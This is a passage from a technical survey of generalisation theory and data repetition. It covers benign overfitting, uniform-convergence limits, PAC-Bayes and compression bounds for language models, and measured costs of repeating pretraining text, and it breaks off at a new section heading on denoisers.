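The experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity. For a class that can fit random labels perfectly, the term 2R_n is 1, so with a training error of zero and δ = 0.05 the bound on the population error is

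0 + 1 + √(ln 20/100,000) = 1.005.

Inception misclassified 14.3 per cent of the 10,000 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, its population error is within 1.4 percentage points of that figure, with 95 per cent confidence.

### When fitting noise is harmless

Linear regression with more coefficients than examples can also fit noise exactly. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then give a training loss of zero, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the shortest. Zhang and colleagues explain that this happens because each step adds multiples of training inputs to the coefficients, and only one combination of training inputs fits the data exactly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, a method of this kind had a test error of only 1.2 per cent.

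Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the shortest exact fit predicts almost as well as the best linear predictor. Let θ\* be the best coefficients, let σ² be the noise variance, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the input's covariance matrix, which are its variances along the principal directions. For each k, define two effective counts of the directions after the first k:

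r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If p directions remain and they have equal variance, both counts equal p. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. For inputs and noise with light tails, the noise contributes an excess loss of order

σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}).

A separate term for the distortion of θ\* is small if r₀ is small compared with n. Bartlett and colleagues therefore call a sequence of covariances benign if, as n grows,

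r₀/n → 0, k\*/n → 0 and n/R_{k\*} → 0.

The input's total variance divided by its largest variance in any direction must be small compared with n. Only a few directions may have a large variance, and far more than n directions must have small variances of similar size.

For example, let n = 1,000, and let the input have 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001. Suppose θ\* uses only the strong directions. The weak parts of two training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so adding a small multiple of one input's weak part to the fitted coefficients can remove the residual at that point with little effect on the others. A new input's weak part is nearly orthogonal to these additions. For normally distributed inputs, they raise the population loss by about nσ²/(p − n − 1), or 0.01σ² with p = 100,000. Estimating the 10 strong coefficients adds another 0.01σ².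 The fit also shrinks these coefficients by about 1 per cent, which adds 0.0001‖θ\*‖².

The training loss is therefore 0 and the population loss is about 1.02σ². The generalisation gap is about as large as the noise variance σ², but the excess loss is only 2 per cent of σ². With 2,000 weak directions of the same total variance, fitting the noise would double the population loss.

In a fixed infinite-dimensional space, few covariances are benign. If λ_k = 1/k², then r_k is about k, so k\* grows in proportion to n and the excess loss does not vanish. Bartlett and colleagues show that eigenvalues 1/(k ln^β(k + 1)) are benign for β > 1, since they decrease just fast enough to have a finite sum. In finite dimensions, the condition is much easier to meet. Even if the main eigenvalues decay exponentially, a small equal variance in many more than n directions is enough, as long as the sum of these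 variances is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

### The reversed sample

A network that fits noisy labels exactly has zero training error, but its test error is at least the noise level, so any valid bound on the gap between the two must be at least that large. Nagarajan and Kolter showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that uniform convergence bounds can be too large to be useful even when the labels have no noise and the true gap is almost zero.

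They first computed existing bounds for networks trained on MNIST, each five layers deep and 1,024 units wide. As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell as n^(−0.43). But the weights also moved further from their starting values, and two published bounds that depend on such distances grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). Training updated the weights after every example. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with n.

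Their theoretical example is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it determines the label. The second consists of D independent normal coordinates with variance 32/D each, so its squared length is about 32. Starting from zero, one gradient step gives the weights

w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢx₂ᵢ,

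where x₂ᵢ is the noise part of training input i. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, so it is right when the score y(w·x) is positive.

The first part of the input always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to the score. On a new example, the noise part contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is 1 when D = 1,024n. The classifier then errs on about 3 new examples in 100,000. On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32 to the score, so all training scores are close to 36 and the training error is zero.

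Reversing the sign of the noise part in every training example changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier misclassifies every reversed example. But normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample has the same distribution as the original.

A uniform bound with failure probability δ can exclude a set of samples of total probability δ, but it must hold for every other sample and every classifier in the class. Suppose the class contains only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining samples. A random sample and its reversal both remain with probability at least 1 − 2δ. So if δ ≤ 1/4, training on at least one remaining sample produces an accurate classifier that misclassifies every point in another remaining sample. This classifier's loss is 1 on the second sample but almost 0 on the population, so the bound on the difference must be almost 1.

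Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. They drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that training finds a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points.

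The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit |L(f) − L_n(f)|. The reversed sample gives a high training loss to a classifier with low population loss, but a guarantee only has to rule out the opposite error. If every classifier in the class has a population loss below ε, then L(f) − L_n(f) cannot exceed ε. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limit but note that existing techniques bound both sides and say that making them one-sided is not easy. Their result also leaves open whether uniform bounds can work for training with explicit regularisation.

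### Surrogates and exact fits

One reply keeps uniform convergence but applies it to a different predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare f̂ with a surrogate g, which may have a higher training loss but has a gap that is easier to control:

L(f̂) = L_n(g) + [L(g) − L_n(g)] + [L(f̂) − L(g)].

Surrogates for f̂ can be built by averaging over part of the randomness in the sample or by changing the label noise. In examples of this approach, f̂ fits the data exactly and has a small population loss, but no fixed class containing it has a tight two-sided bound. The surrogates, however, belong to classes in which the gap between training and population loss is uniformly small.

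In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, we can take g to be the classifier with w₂ set to zero. Since w₁ is the same for every sample, g is a fixed predictor, and it makes no errors. The first bracket is therefore zero, and the second is 3 in 100,000. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this simplified classifier but objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original does well. The second bracket supplies the missing part of the explanation, but calculating it requires knowing the distribution of the noise, which is unknown for real data.

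In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) restrict the class to predictors that fit the sample exactly. These all have zero training loss, so a uniform bound on the gap between population and training loss is also a bound on their population loss. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the bound depends on the Gaussian width of the class, which is the mean of the largest inner product between a member of the class and a random normal vector. If the coefficient vectors have length at most B, the leading term is B²T/n, where T is the total variance of the inputs in their low-variance directions.

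In the example with 100,000 weak directions, the shortest exact fit has squared length of about ‖θ\*‖² + 100σ², and T = 10. The leading term of the bound is therefore σ² + 0.01‖θ\*‖², which is close to the actual population loss of 1.02σ². The bound also covers other exact fits of similar length, and it rises by only 10 per cent if the squared length is 10 per cent above the minimum. Koehler and colleagues use this approach to recover, for Gaussian data, the consistency result of Bartlett and colleagues, and to prove a new one for exact fits that minimise the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A uniform bound can therefore explain benign overfitting, at least in linear regression.

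### Stability and distance between distributions

Other bounds depend on the training algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example never changes the learned predictor's loss on any example by more than β. To see how this limits the gap, let f̂ᵢ be the predictor trained after replacing example i with an independent new one. Example i is new to f̂ᵢ, so the mean loss of f̂ᵢ on it equals the mean population loss of f̂. Therefore

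E[L(f̂) − L_n(f̂)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[loss of f̂ᵢ on example i − loss of f̂ on example i] ≤ β.

β is of order 1/n for the strongly convex losses discussed earlier, but at least 0.9 for Inception. Uniform stability covers every possible data set, including randomly labelled ones, and the same training procedure produced a gap of 90 percentage points on random labels. The stability bound for true labels is therefore also at least 90 percentage points, although the measured gap was 14. Zhang and colleagues note that weaker definitions of stability take the data into account, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the gap itself and has been hard to use.

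Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, instead use the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution P_n and the true distribution P. This is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The gap between the training loss and the expected loss is at most this distance multiplied by the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the example. Their bounds cover unbounded losses, such as the absolute error, and can be calculated before training.

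Nguwi and Privault's bound is of order n^(−1/2) when the test data are independent of the training data, and n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)) otherwise, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For the cropped CIFAR10 images and ten outputs, halving the second bound would take 2^2,362 times as many examples. That bound uses the Wasserstein distance, which covers every function with a limited slope, most of which no training run would produce.

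### Priors and compressed networks

The union bound gave every predictor the same share of the failure probability, but the shares can be unequal. Before seeing the data, give each predictor h in a countable class a prior probability P(h), and allow its bound to fail with probability δP(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ. For losses in [0, 1], Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

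L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

If some code fixed in advance describes h in C bits, we can set P(h) = 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. The bound then depends on the length of the learned predictor's description instead of the size of the class.

With 32 bits for each of Inception's weights, the limit on the gap for n = 50,000 is about 19. The limit falls to 0.26 for a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, and a limit of 0.1 requires a description of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Unlike bounds based on VC dimension or uniform stability, this one can be lower for true labels than for random ones. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits on average, so a network that fits them all needs a description at least that long on average, which gives a limit of 1.07. True labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter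 description.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to continuous weights by assessing a random predictor. Let P be a prior distribution over predictors and let Q be a distribution chosen after seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L_n] + √((KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where KL(Q, P) is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q has moved from P. If P and Q are normal distributions with variance s² for each weight, centred on the starting weights and the trained weights, then KL(Q, P) is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2s². More noise in the weights reduces this term, so networks that tolerate noise get better bounds.

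In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, no noise level s brings the PAC-Bayes bound below one half, the error rate of a coin flip. The squared length of the trained weights is about 36n, so the complexity term is at least 3/s. Noise in the weights adds a random amount with standard deviation 5.7s to each score, and the training scores are only 36 without it. For s = 10, for example, the complexity term is 0.30 and the noisy classifier's training error is 26 per cent, so the bound is at least 0.56. Nagarajan and Kolter prove more generally that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples.

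### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the preceding text. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mix the model's probabilities with a small share α of uniform guessing. With V possible tokens, the loss then varies over a range of at most

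Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits,

and the compression bound applies once its square-root term is multiplied by Δ.

Tokens in the same document depend on each other, so the researchers treated whole documents as independent examples. This left relatively few examples, so they needed to compress the models extremely. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, and allowed the weights to vary only within a small random set of directions. For the version with 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits per token and the held-out loss was 10.53, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. An ordinarily trained model of the same size had a held-out loss of 4.35, but its bound was 70.76. The bound was fairly tight only for the compressed model, which often wrote ungrammatical text.

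In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used individual tokens as examples. For a fixed model, the difference between each token's loss and its conditional mean given the preceding text has mean zero given that text, although the differences are dependent. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, so the number of tokens m replaces the number of documents in the bound. The models then need only moderate compression, and Lotfi and colleagues could use existing ones after rounding their weights to a few bits each.

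For LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta with about 7 billion weights, they used weights of 2 bits and a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The description length is about 14 billion bits, or 9.7 billion in natural-logarithm units. If the mixture contains 3 per cent uniform guessing, Δ is about 20 bits, and the complexity term is

20 × √(9.7 × 10⁹/(2 × 1.2 × 10¹²)) ≈ 1.3 bits per token.

The training loss was measured on only 10,000 tokens, which adds about 0.2 bits more to the bound. The published bound is 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for uniform guessing. For the model with 70 billion weights, the complexity term is √10 times larger, at about 4 bits, and this increase outweighs the larger model's lower training loss. Its bound is 6.39 bits in one table and 6.14 in another.

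Lotfi and colleagues also calculated bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a fixed number of preceding ones. The best Markov chain bound on OpenWebText was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2 with 124 million weights. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some produced by short formulas and some random, and rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the random sequences much sooner than the formula-based ones, as one would expect if patterns take fewer bits to store than arbitrary facts.

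The token-level guarantee covers new next tokens drawn after the contexts already in the data, but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative, because many contexts allow several continuations. They approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that it had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other language tasks.

### The loss variance returns

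Azuma's inequality, like Hoeffding's, uses only the range of the loss. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced it with an inequality of the type that David Freedman published in 1975, which does for dependent sequences what Bernstein's does for independent ones. Let C be the model's description length in natural-logarithm units divided by the number of training tokens, ignoring a negligible term for δ. Up to constants, Azuma's inequality limits the gap to Δ√C. The new limit is

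ΔC + S√C,

where S measures how much the loss varies from token to token. If S is small, the limit is nearly proportional to C, which is much smaller than √C when the model is short compared with its data.

Freedman's inequality uses the variance of the loss around its conditional mean, which depends on the unknown distribution of text. Finzi and colleagues replace that mean with the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. This average can be calculated before the next token arrives, so the proof still works, and S can be computed entirely from the data and the model.

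For a smoothed model with rounded weights, their full bound on the loss, now in natural-logarithm units (nats), is

training loss + C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + rounding cost.

The term √(2C) comes from mixing in uniform guesses. The paper's typical case has 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, so C is about 1/9. The four added terms are about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, a total of 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. For the same C, Azuma's inequality would allow a gap of at least 2.6 nats before adding the increases from smoothing and rounding.

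The table compares the results in bits per token. The measured losses in the first two rows come from held-out text, and the last is a typical training loss.

| Model | Training data for the bound | Bound | Measured loss | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124 million weights, heavily compressed | 9 billion tokens, by document | 12.12 | 10.53 | 15.62 |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 9 billion tokens, by document | 70.76 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
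| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded | 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | – | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights, rounded | 9 billion tokens | 10.47 | – | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | – | 14.97 |
| Typical case of Finzi and colleagues | 20 tokens per weight | 5.5 | 2.9 | 15.6 |

The token-level bounds are far below the loss of uniform guessing, but they are still loose. The bound is typically almost twice the training loss, while Finzi and colleagues describe the generalization gap observed in practice as extremely small when a model makes only a few passes over its data.

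They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, after rounding each weight to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because it no longer worked well after rounding. The variation S decreased with the number of weights N roughly as 0.27 + 8337N^(−0.54), which is 0.75 for 70 million weights and 0.38 for a billion. The term S√C therefore falls from about 0.28 to 0.14 nats. But the terms C ln V and √(2C), about 1.5 and 0.5 nats, stay the same as the models grow, because the number of tokens per weight is fixed.

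Larger models may have shorter descriptions than their weight counts suggest. A sender can transmit a model by sending its training data instead of its weights, encoding each token with the model as it stands at that point in training. The receiver trains an identical copy as the tokens arrive and ends up with the same final model. The information in that model is roughly the sum, over all training tokens, of the loss during training minus the final model's loss. For Pythia models with N weights, this sum grew as about N^(0.5), whereas the number of bits needed to store the weights grows in proportion to N. Storing the weights gave the better bound at the sizes tested, but Finzi and colleagues expect the order to reverse at 20 to 30 billion weights. The calculation takes the shape of the training curve as given, so it does not explain why networks trained on text absorb so little information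 per weight.

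## Training on a fixed sample compared with fresh data (2020–2026)

The training loss underestimates the loss on new data because it is measured on examples the model has already learned from. If training never repeated an example, the loss on each new example would be unbiased. Developers of large language models long came close to this by training in a single pass over a huge collection of text. As new text runs short, they repeat data more often, and researchers have measured how much this repetition harms performance.

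### One pass over fresh data

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. Let θ_t be the parameters before step t, and let ℓ(Z, θ) be the loss on example Z. Step t takes an example Z_t and changes the parameters to

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇ℓ(Z_t, θ_t),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. (In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples.) In a single pass, θ_t depends only on earlier examples, so Z_t is independent of it. For a smooth loss,

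E[∇ℓ(Z_t, θ_t) | θ_t] = ∇L(θ_t) and E[ℓ(Z_t, θ_t) | θ_t] = L(θ_t).

Each step therefore follows the slope of the population loss on average. The loss on an example, recorded just before the model trains on it, is an unbiased estimate of the current population loss.

When each step uses a fresh example, the difference ℓ(Z_t, θ_t) − L(θ_t) has mean zero given the earlier examples. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and their average over T steps has variance v/T, where v is the loss variance averaged over the steps. By Chebyshev's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average recorded loss is within √(v/(Tδ)) of the average population loss of the T models. This is the same bound as for one fixed predictor, with no extra term for the size of the class. The bound applies to the average over the run, not to the final model. But because the squared loss is convex in the prediction,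 a predictor that averages the predictions of all T models has a population loss no higher than the average of their population losses.

The bias begins with the second pass over the sample. Suppose again that outputs are 11 or 9 with equal probability and that the model is a constant. With learning rate 1/(2t) at step t, gradient descent keeps the constant equal to the mean of the outputs so far. After 100 examples, its expected loss is 1.01 on a new example but 0.99 when training returns to the first example. The gradients on the second pass are biased too. If the sample mean is 10.04, the population gradient is 0.08, which would move the constant back towards 10, but the average gradient over the sample is zero.

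To first order, a step on example Z lowers the loss on Z by about η‖∇ℓ‖² but the expected loss on a new example by only η‖∇L‖². The bias is the mean difference, η·tr(J), where J is the covariance matrix of the gradient. For the last of the 100 examples, η = 1/200 and J = 4, so the bias is 0.02, the difference between 1.01 and 0.99. When the learning rate is small, an example seen once still gives an almost unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

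A single pass removes the bias, but having little data still causes error. After 100 examples, the constant still has an expected excess loss of 0.01. A program can draw new points at every step if the sampling distribution is known, as in some equation solvers, but somebody has to collect new photographs or text.

### The real world and the ideal world

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared pairs of training runs that differ only in whether they reuse data. In the "real world", a network takes t steps on a fixed sample of n examples. In the "ideal world", the same network takes t steps with the same batch size and learning rates, but every batch is new. Then

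test error (real) = test error (ideal) + [test error (real) − test error (ideal)].

"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" calls the difference in test error between a model trained on a fixed sample and one trained on fresh data the bootstrap error, after Efron's bootstrap, which replaces draws from a population with repeated draws from a sample. Both terms of the difference measure performance on new data, whereas the generalisation gap subtracts training error, so it equals the test error when a network's training error is zero.

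In the ideal world, matching 100 epochs (passes) over 50,000 images takes 5 million different images. Nakkiran and colleagues generated 6 million small images with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled them with an accurate classifier. They called the result CIFAR-5m, used 5 million images for training and kept the rest for testing. The images are realistic enough that a network trained on 50,000 of them correctly classified 91.2 per cent of the real CIFAR-10 test images.

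Their second task was to classify real photographs from ImageNet as hunting dogs or birds. The dataset had 155,000 photographs, too few for an exact ideal world. The real-world model trained on 10,000 of them for 120 epochs, while the model in the approximate ideal world went through all 155,000 fewer than eight times, with different random crops and reflections on each pass.

They measured "soft error", one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and stopped both runs when the real-world training error reached 1 per cent or the epochs ran out. After that point the real-world network hardly changes, whereas the ideal one can keep improving. On CIFAR-5m they tested standard architectures, from fully connected networks to convolutional ones, at three learning rates. The final soft errors were very close, although the ideal world had 100 times as many distinct images.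 For 500 randomly generated convolutional networks, with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the two soft errors were often within 3 per cent of each other. The dog-and-bird networks gave similar results.

A convolutional network with 6.6 million weights and a fully connected network with 1.2 billion both reached nearly zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. The fully connected network could represent every function that the convolutional one could, so counting weights or functions would not have explained the difference. The speed of learning from fresh data did explain it. In the ideal world, where training uses only fresh data, the convolutional network learned much faster, and each network's test error was nearly the same as when it trained on the fixed sample.

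More data reduced the bootstrap error, but its main effect was to let real-world training run longer before the network had fitted its sample. Random cropping and reflection worked mostly in the same way. For a residual network, they made little difference in the ideal world but delayed convergence in the real one.

### Where the two worlds come apart

The agreement holds for soft error and, to a lesser extent, for ordinary error, but not for the loss the networks minimised. In the same residual networks, the test loss diverged drastically between training on a fixed sample and training on fresh data. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that continued training on a fixed sample makes the weights grow and pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. A confident mistake then adds far more to the logarithmic loss, though it still counts as one mistake. In separate runs with the squared loss,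 the gap in test error was reasonably small, with some deviations among the most accurate networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found larger gaps between training on a fixed sample and on fresh data when samples were small and when they didn't use random cropping and reflection. The gap can also be large in linear regression. In their example, the input has 1,000 independent normal coordinates, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.1, and the output equals the first coordinate. Gradient descent on the population loss drives that loss to zero. On 20 examples, gradient descent from zero recovers only about a sixth of the correct coefficient, because it spreads the fit over the many weak coordinates, and the population loss stays at about 0.7. When they changed the output to the sign of the first coordinate and used 100 examples, the results of fixed-sample and fresh-data training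 stayed close while the generalisation gap grew. No linear predictor can get below a loss of 0.36 on that task, so fresh data had less room to improve the result.

The framework therefore replaces one unexplained gap with another that is often smaller. Nakkiran and colleagues did not prove a general bound on the bootstrap error, and they left explaining why it is small for image classifiers to future work.

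### Repeated text

The comparison helps language model developers decide whether to repeat text they already have. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion weights. One model with 8.7 billion weights made four passes over the same 44 billion tokens, and its loss on held-out text was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

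They summarised their results by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. With U unique tokens and r repetitions after the first epoch, the equivalent is

U + U·r\*(1 − e^(−r/r\*)), with r\* ≈ 15.

Under the formula, three repetitions are worth 2.7 epochs of fresh data, fifteen are worth 9.5, and unlimited repetition is worth only 15. When repetitions are few, the formula treats repeated data as almost equal to fresh data, which Muennighoff and colleagues noted is consistent with the Deep Bootstrap. But the equivalent amount of fresh data never decreases as repetitions are added, so the formula cannot describe a loss that rises with further training. The loss did rise in some of their runs, for example at 44 epochs, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss in those runs.

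Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, ran the closest equivalent of the real and ideal worlds for text. They trained models of the same size for the same number of steps on either repeated or fresh tokens. For a model with N weights, U unique tokens and R epochs, the extra held-out loss from repetition was about

0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1)N/U.

N here includes the embedding weights, which represent individual tokens. If a model trains on 20 tokens per weight in total, four epochs give z = 0.6 and raise the loss by about 0.012 bits per byte, while sixteen epochs give z = 12 and raise it by about 0.29. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs at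 300 tokens per weight.

The order of repetition also affected the held-out loss, which rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte when Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row instead of going through the whole text each time. Yet the gap between the loss on unseen text and the loss on text already used for training almost vanished. The model was a poor predictor with a small gap, like the rule that always returns 0.

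### When the loss starts to rise

As a model repeats its data, the training loss keeps falling but the held-out loss eventually rises. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a standard model reached its minimum held-out loss of 4.015 at epoch 16, and the loss then rose steadily until epoch 100. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a minimum at about five epochs on a Korean collection of only 7.4 million tokens, and a rise of 2.7 to 2.8 nats by epoch 32.

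With the same data, larger models reach their lowest held-out loss after fewer epochs. On 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found this minimum at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million weights and about 4 epochs for one with 2 billion. When they increased the data in proportion to the model, the minimum stayed near 4 epochs on web text.

The turning point also depends heavily on the training method. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) also used 1 billion unique tokens but reached the minimum much later. The first row of the table comes from Chai and Xiong, and the others come from Min. The two studies differ in text, optimiser and exact model size, so it is fairer to compare the last three rows with each other.

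| Training method | Best epoch, 127 or 153 million weights | Best epoch, 1.5 or 2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 15 | 4 |
| Tuned weight decay, large batches | 40 | 8 |
| Tuned weight decay, small batches | 112 | 20 |
| The same, with repacked text and decay on shared embeddings | 240 | 32 |

### What delays the rise

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited computing. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, is customarily set to 0.1. At that setting, too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million even after they tuned the number of epochs. The larger model did best with a setting of 3.2, which at its learning rate removes up to 0.32 per cent of each weight per step instead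 of 0.01 per cent.

Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together, and the loss fell steadily as the models grew. They extrapolated it to 3.43 nats for a model with unlimited parameters. The best loss with the usual method was 3.75. The tuned models trained for only 8 or 16 epochs, so strong weight decay did more than allow extra repetition.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how weight decay affects the extra loss from repeating data. In the simplest version of their formula, this extra loss is proportional to the number of repetitions times N/U, and raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the constant of proportionality by about 70 per cent. However, strong weight decay raised the loss in single-epoch training, so it helps only when the data are repeated enough.

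Weak decay can also distort comparisons between methods. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, had seemed to cope better with repetition than models that predict the next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this on 100 million tokens, with losses of 3.60 and 3.88. After stronger decay the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's loss, so the small difference does not favour either method.)

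Min's smaller batches make each gradient noisier. The model with 1.5 billion weights eventually reached a lower training loss with batches of 512 sequences than with batches of 64, but its validation loss was higher, so poor optimisation cannot explain the difference. Min suggests that the noise acts as regularisation. Batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64, because the additional steps fitted the training data more closely without improving validation loss. Moving from 512 to 64 lowered the best validation loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Repacking documents into new sequences at every epoch and applying weight decay to the shared input and output embeddings lowered it further, to 2.946.

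Changing the tokens can also help. Xu and colleagues added a second loss on partly masked text and estimate that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data, even with strong decay. In the Korean experiment, randomly replacing some tokens reduced the later rise in loss from 2.83 to 1.58 nats for a model with 134 million weights, and from 2.73 to 2.04 nats for one with 336 million.

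Another method is to average the outputs of several models trained separately on the same data. For the squared loss, Yang and colleagues explain why this delays the rise. Let C₁ be the mean squared error of one model's prediction, and C₂ the mean product of two different models' errors on the same input. The average of E models has expected squared error

(1/E²)[E·C₁ + E(E − 1)C₂] = C₂ + (C₁ − C₂)/E.

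They analysed linear models on random features, with as many features as training examples and no noise in the outputs. C₁ eventually grew in proportion to the square root of training time, while C₂ stayed bounded. The growing part is therefore variance between models, and averaging E models divides it by E. In their language experiments, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width using the same compute. Kim and colleagues extrapolated that combining averaging, larger models and strong weight decay would reach a loss of 3.17 nats. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match this. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much data.

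### Measured costs and guaranteed limits

These experiments measure the loss of particular models on particular data, so the results include the effects of optimiser, batch size and data order, which most theoretical bounds leave out. The results can be far smaller than a bound would permit. At 20 training tokens per weight, the language-model bound described earlier allowed the population loss to exceed the training loss by about 2.6 bits per token. At the same ratio, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that using four epochs instead of fresh text raises the population loss by about 0.05 bits per token, if a token averages four bytes. The second figure does not tighten the first, because it estimates a difference between two population losses, while the first limits a generalisation gap. A developer choosing between repeating text and collecting more needs the second figure.

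Choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss makes that loss a slightly low estimate of the loss on new data, but Min's validation set of 100 million tokens keeps this effect small. Random variation between training runs also affects the loss, which had a standard deviation of 0.008 across five of Kim and colleagues' runs that differed only in their starting weights and data order.

Results on held-out text, however much is used, don't show what will happen with another model size, training method or kind of data. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised spending extra computing on more epochs before more weights. Lovelace and colleagues gave the opposite advice, and traced the disagreement to constants that the earlier study had taken from another laboratory's experiments. Those constants explained 71 per cent of the variation in the earlier study's single-epoch runs, and refitted ones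 explained 99 per cent. Lovelace and colleagues' models had up to 1 billion weights in the main grid and trained for at most 16 epochs. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion unique tokens, and obtained 214 epochs and more than 22 years of training, but presented these figures only as an illustration.

Whether repeating data helps or hurts can depend on the task and on how performance is measured. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model on worked examples of reasoning. As the number of epochs increased, the training loss approached zero and the validation loss rose substantially, but accuracy on reasoning tasks kept improving. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have given a less accurate model.

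## Denoisers and equation solvers trained on sampled integrals (2021–2026)

Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove noise from a fixed collection of real images. The exact minimiser of their training loss has a simple formula, and a model that used it would only reproduce images from that collection. Other networks solve differential equations by minimising an integral that the training program estimates from sample points. If those points stay fixed, one common training loss has no minimum, because functions far from the solution can make it arbitrarily low.

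### The exact minimiser of the denoising loss

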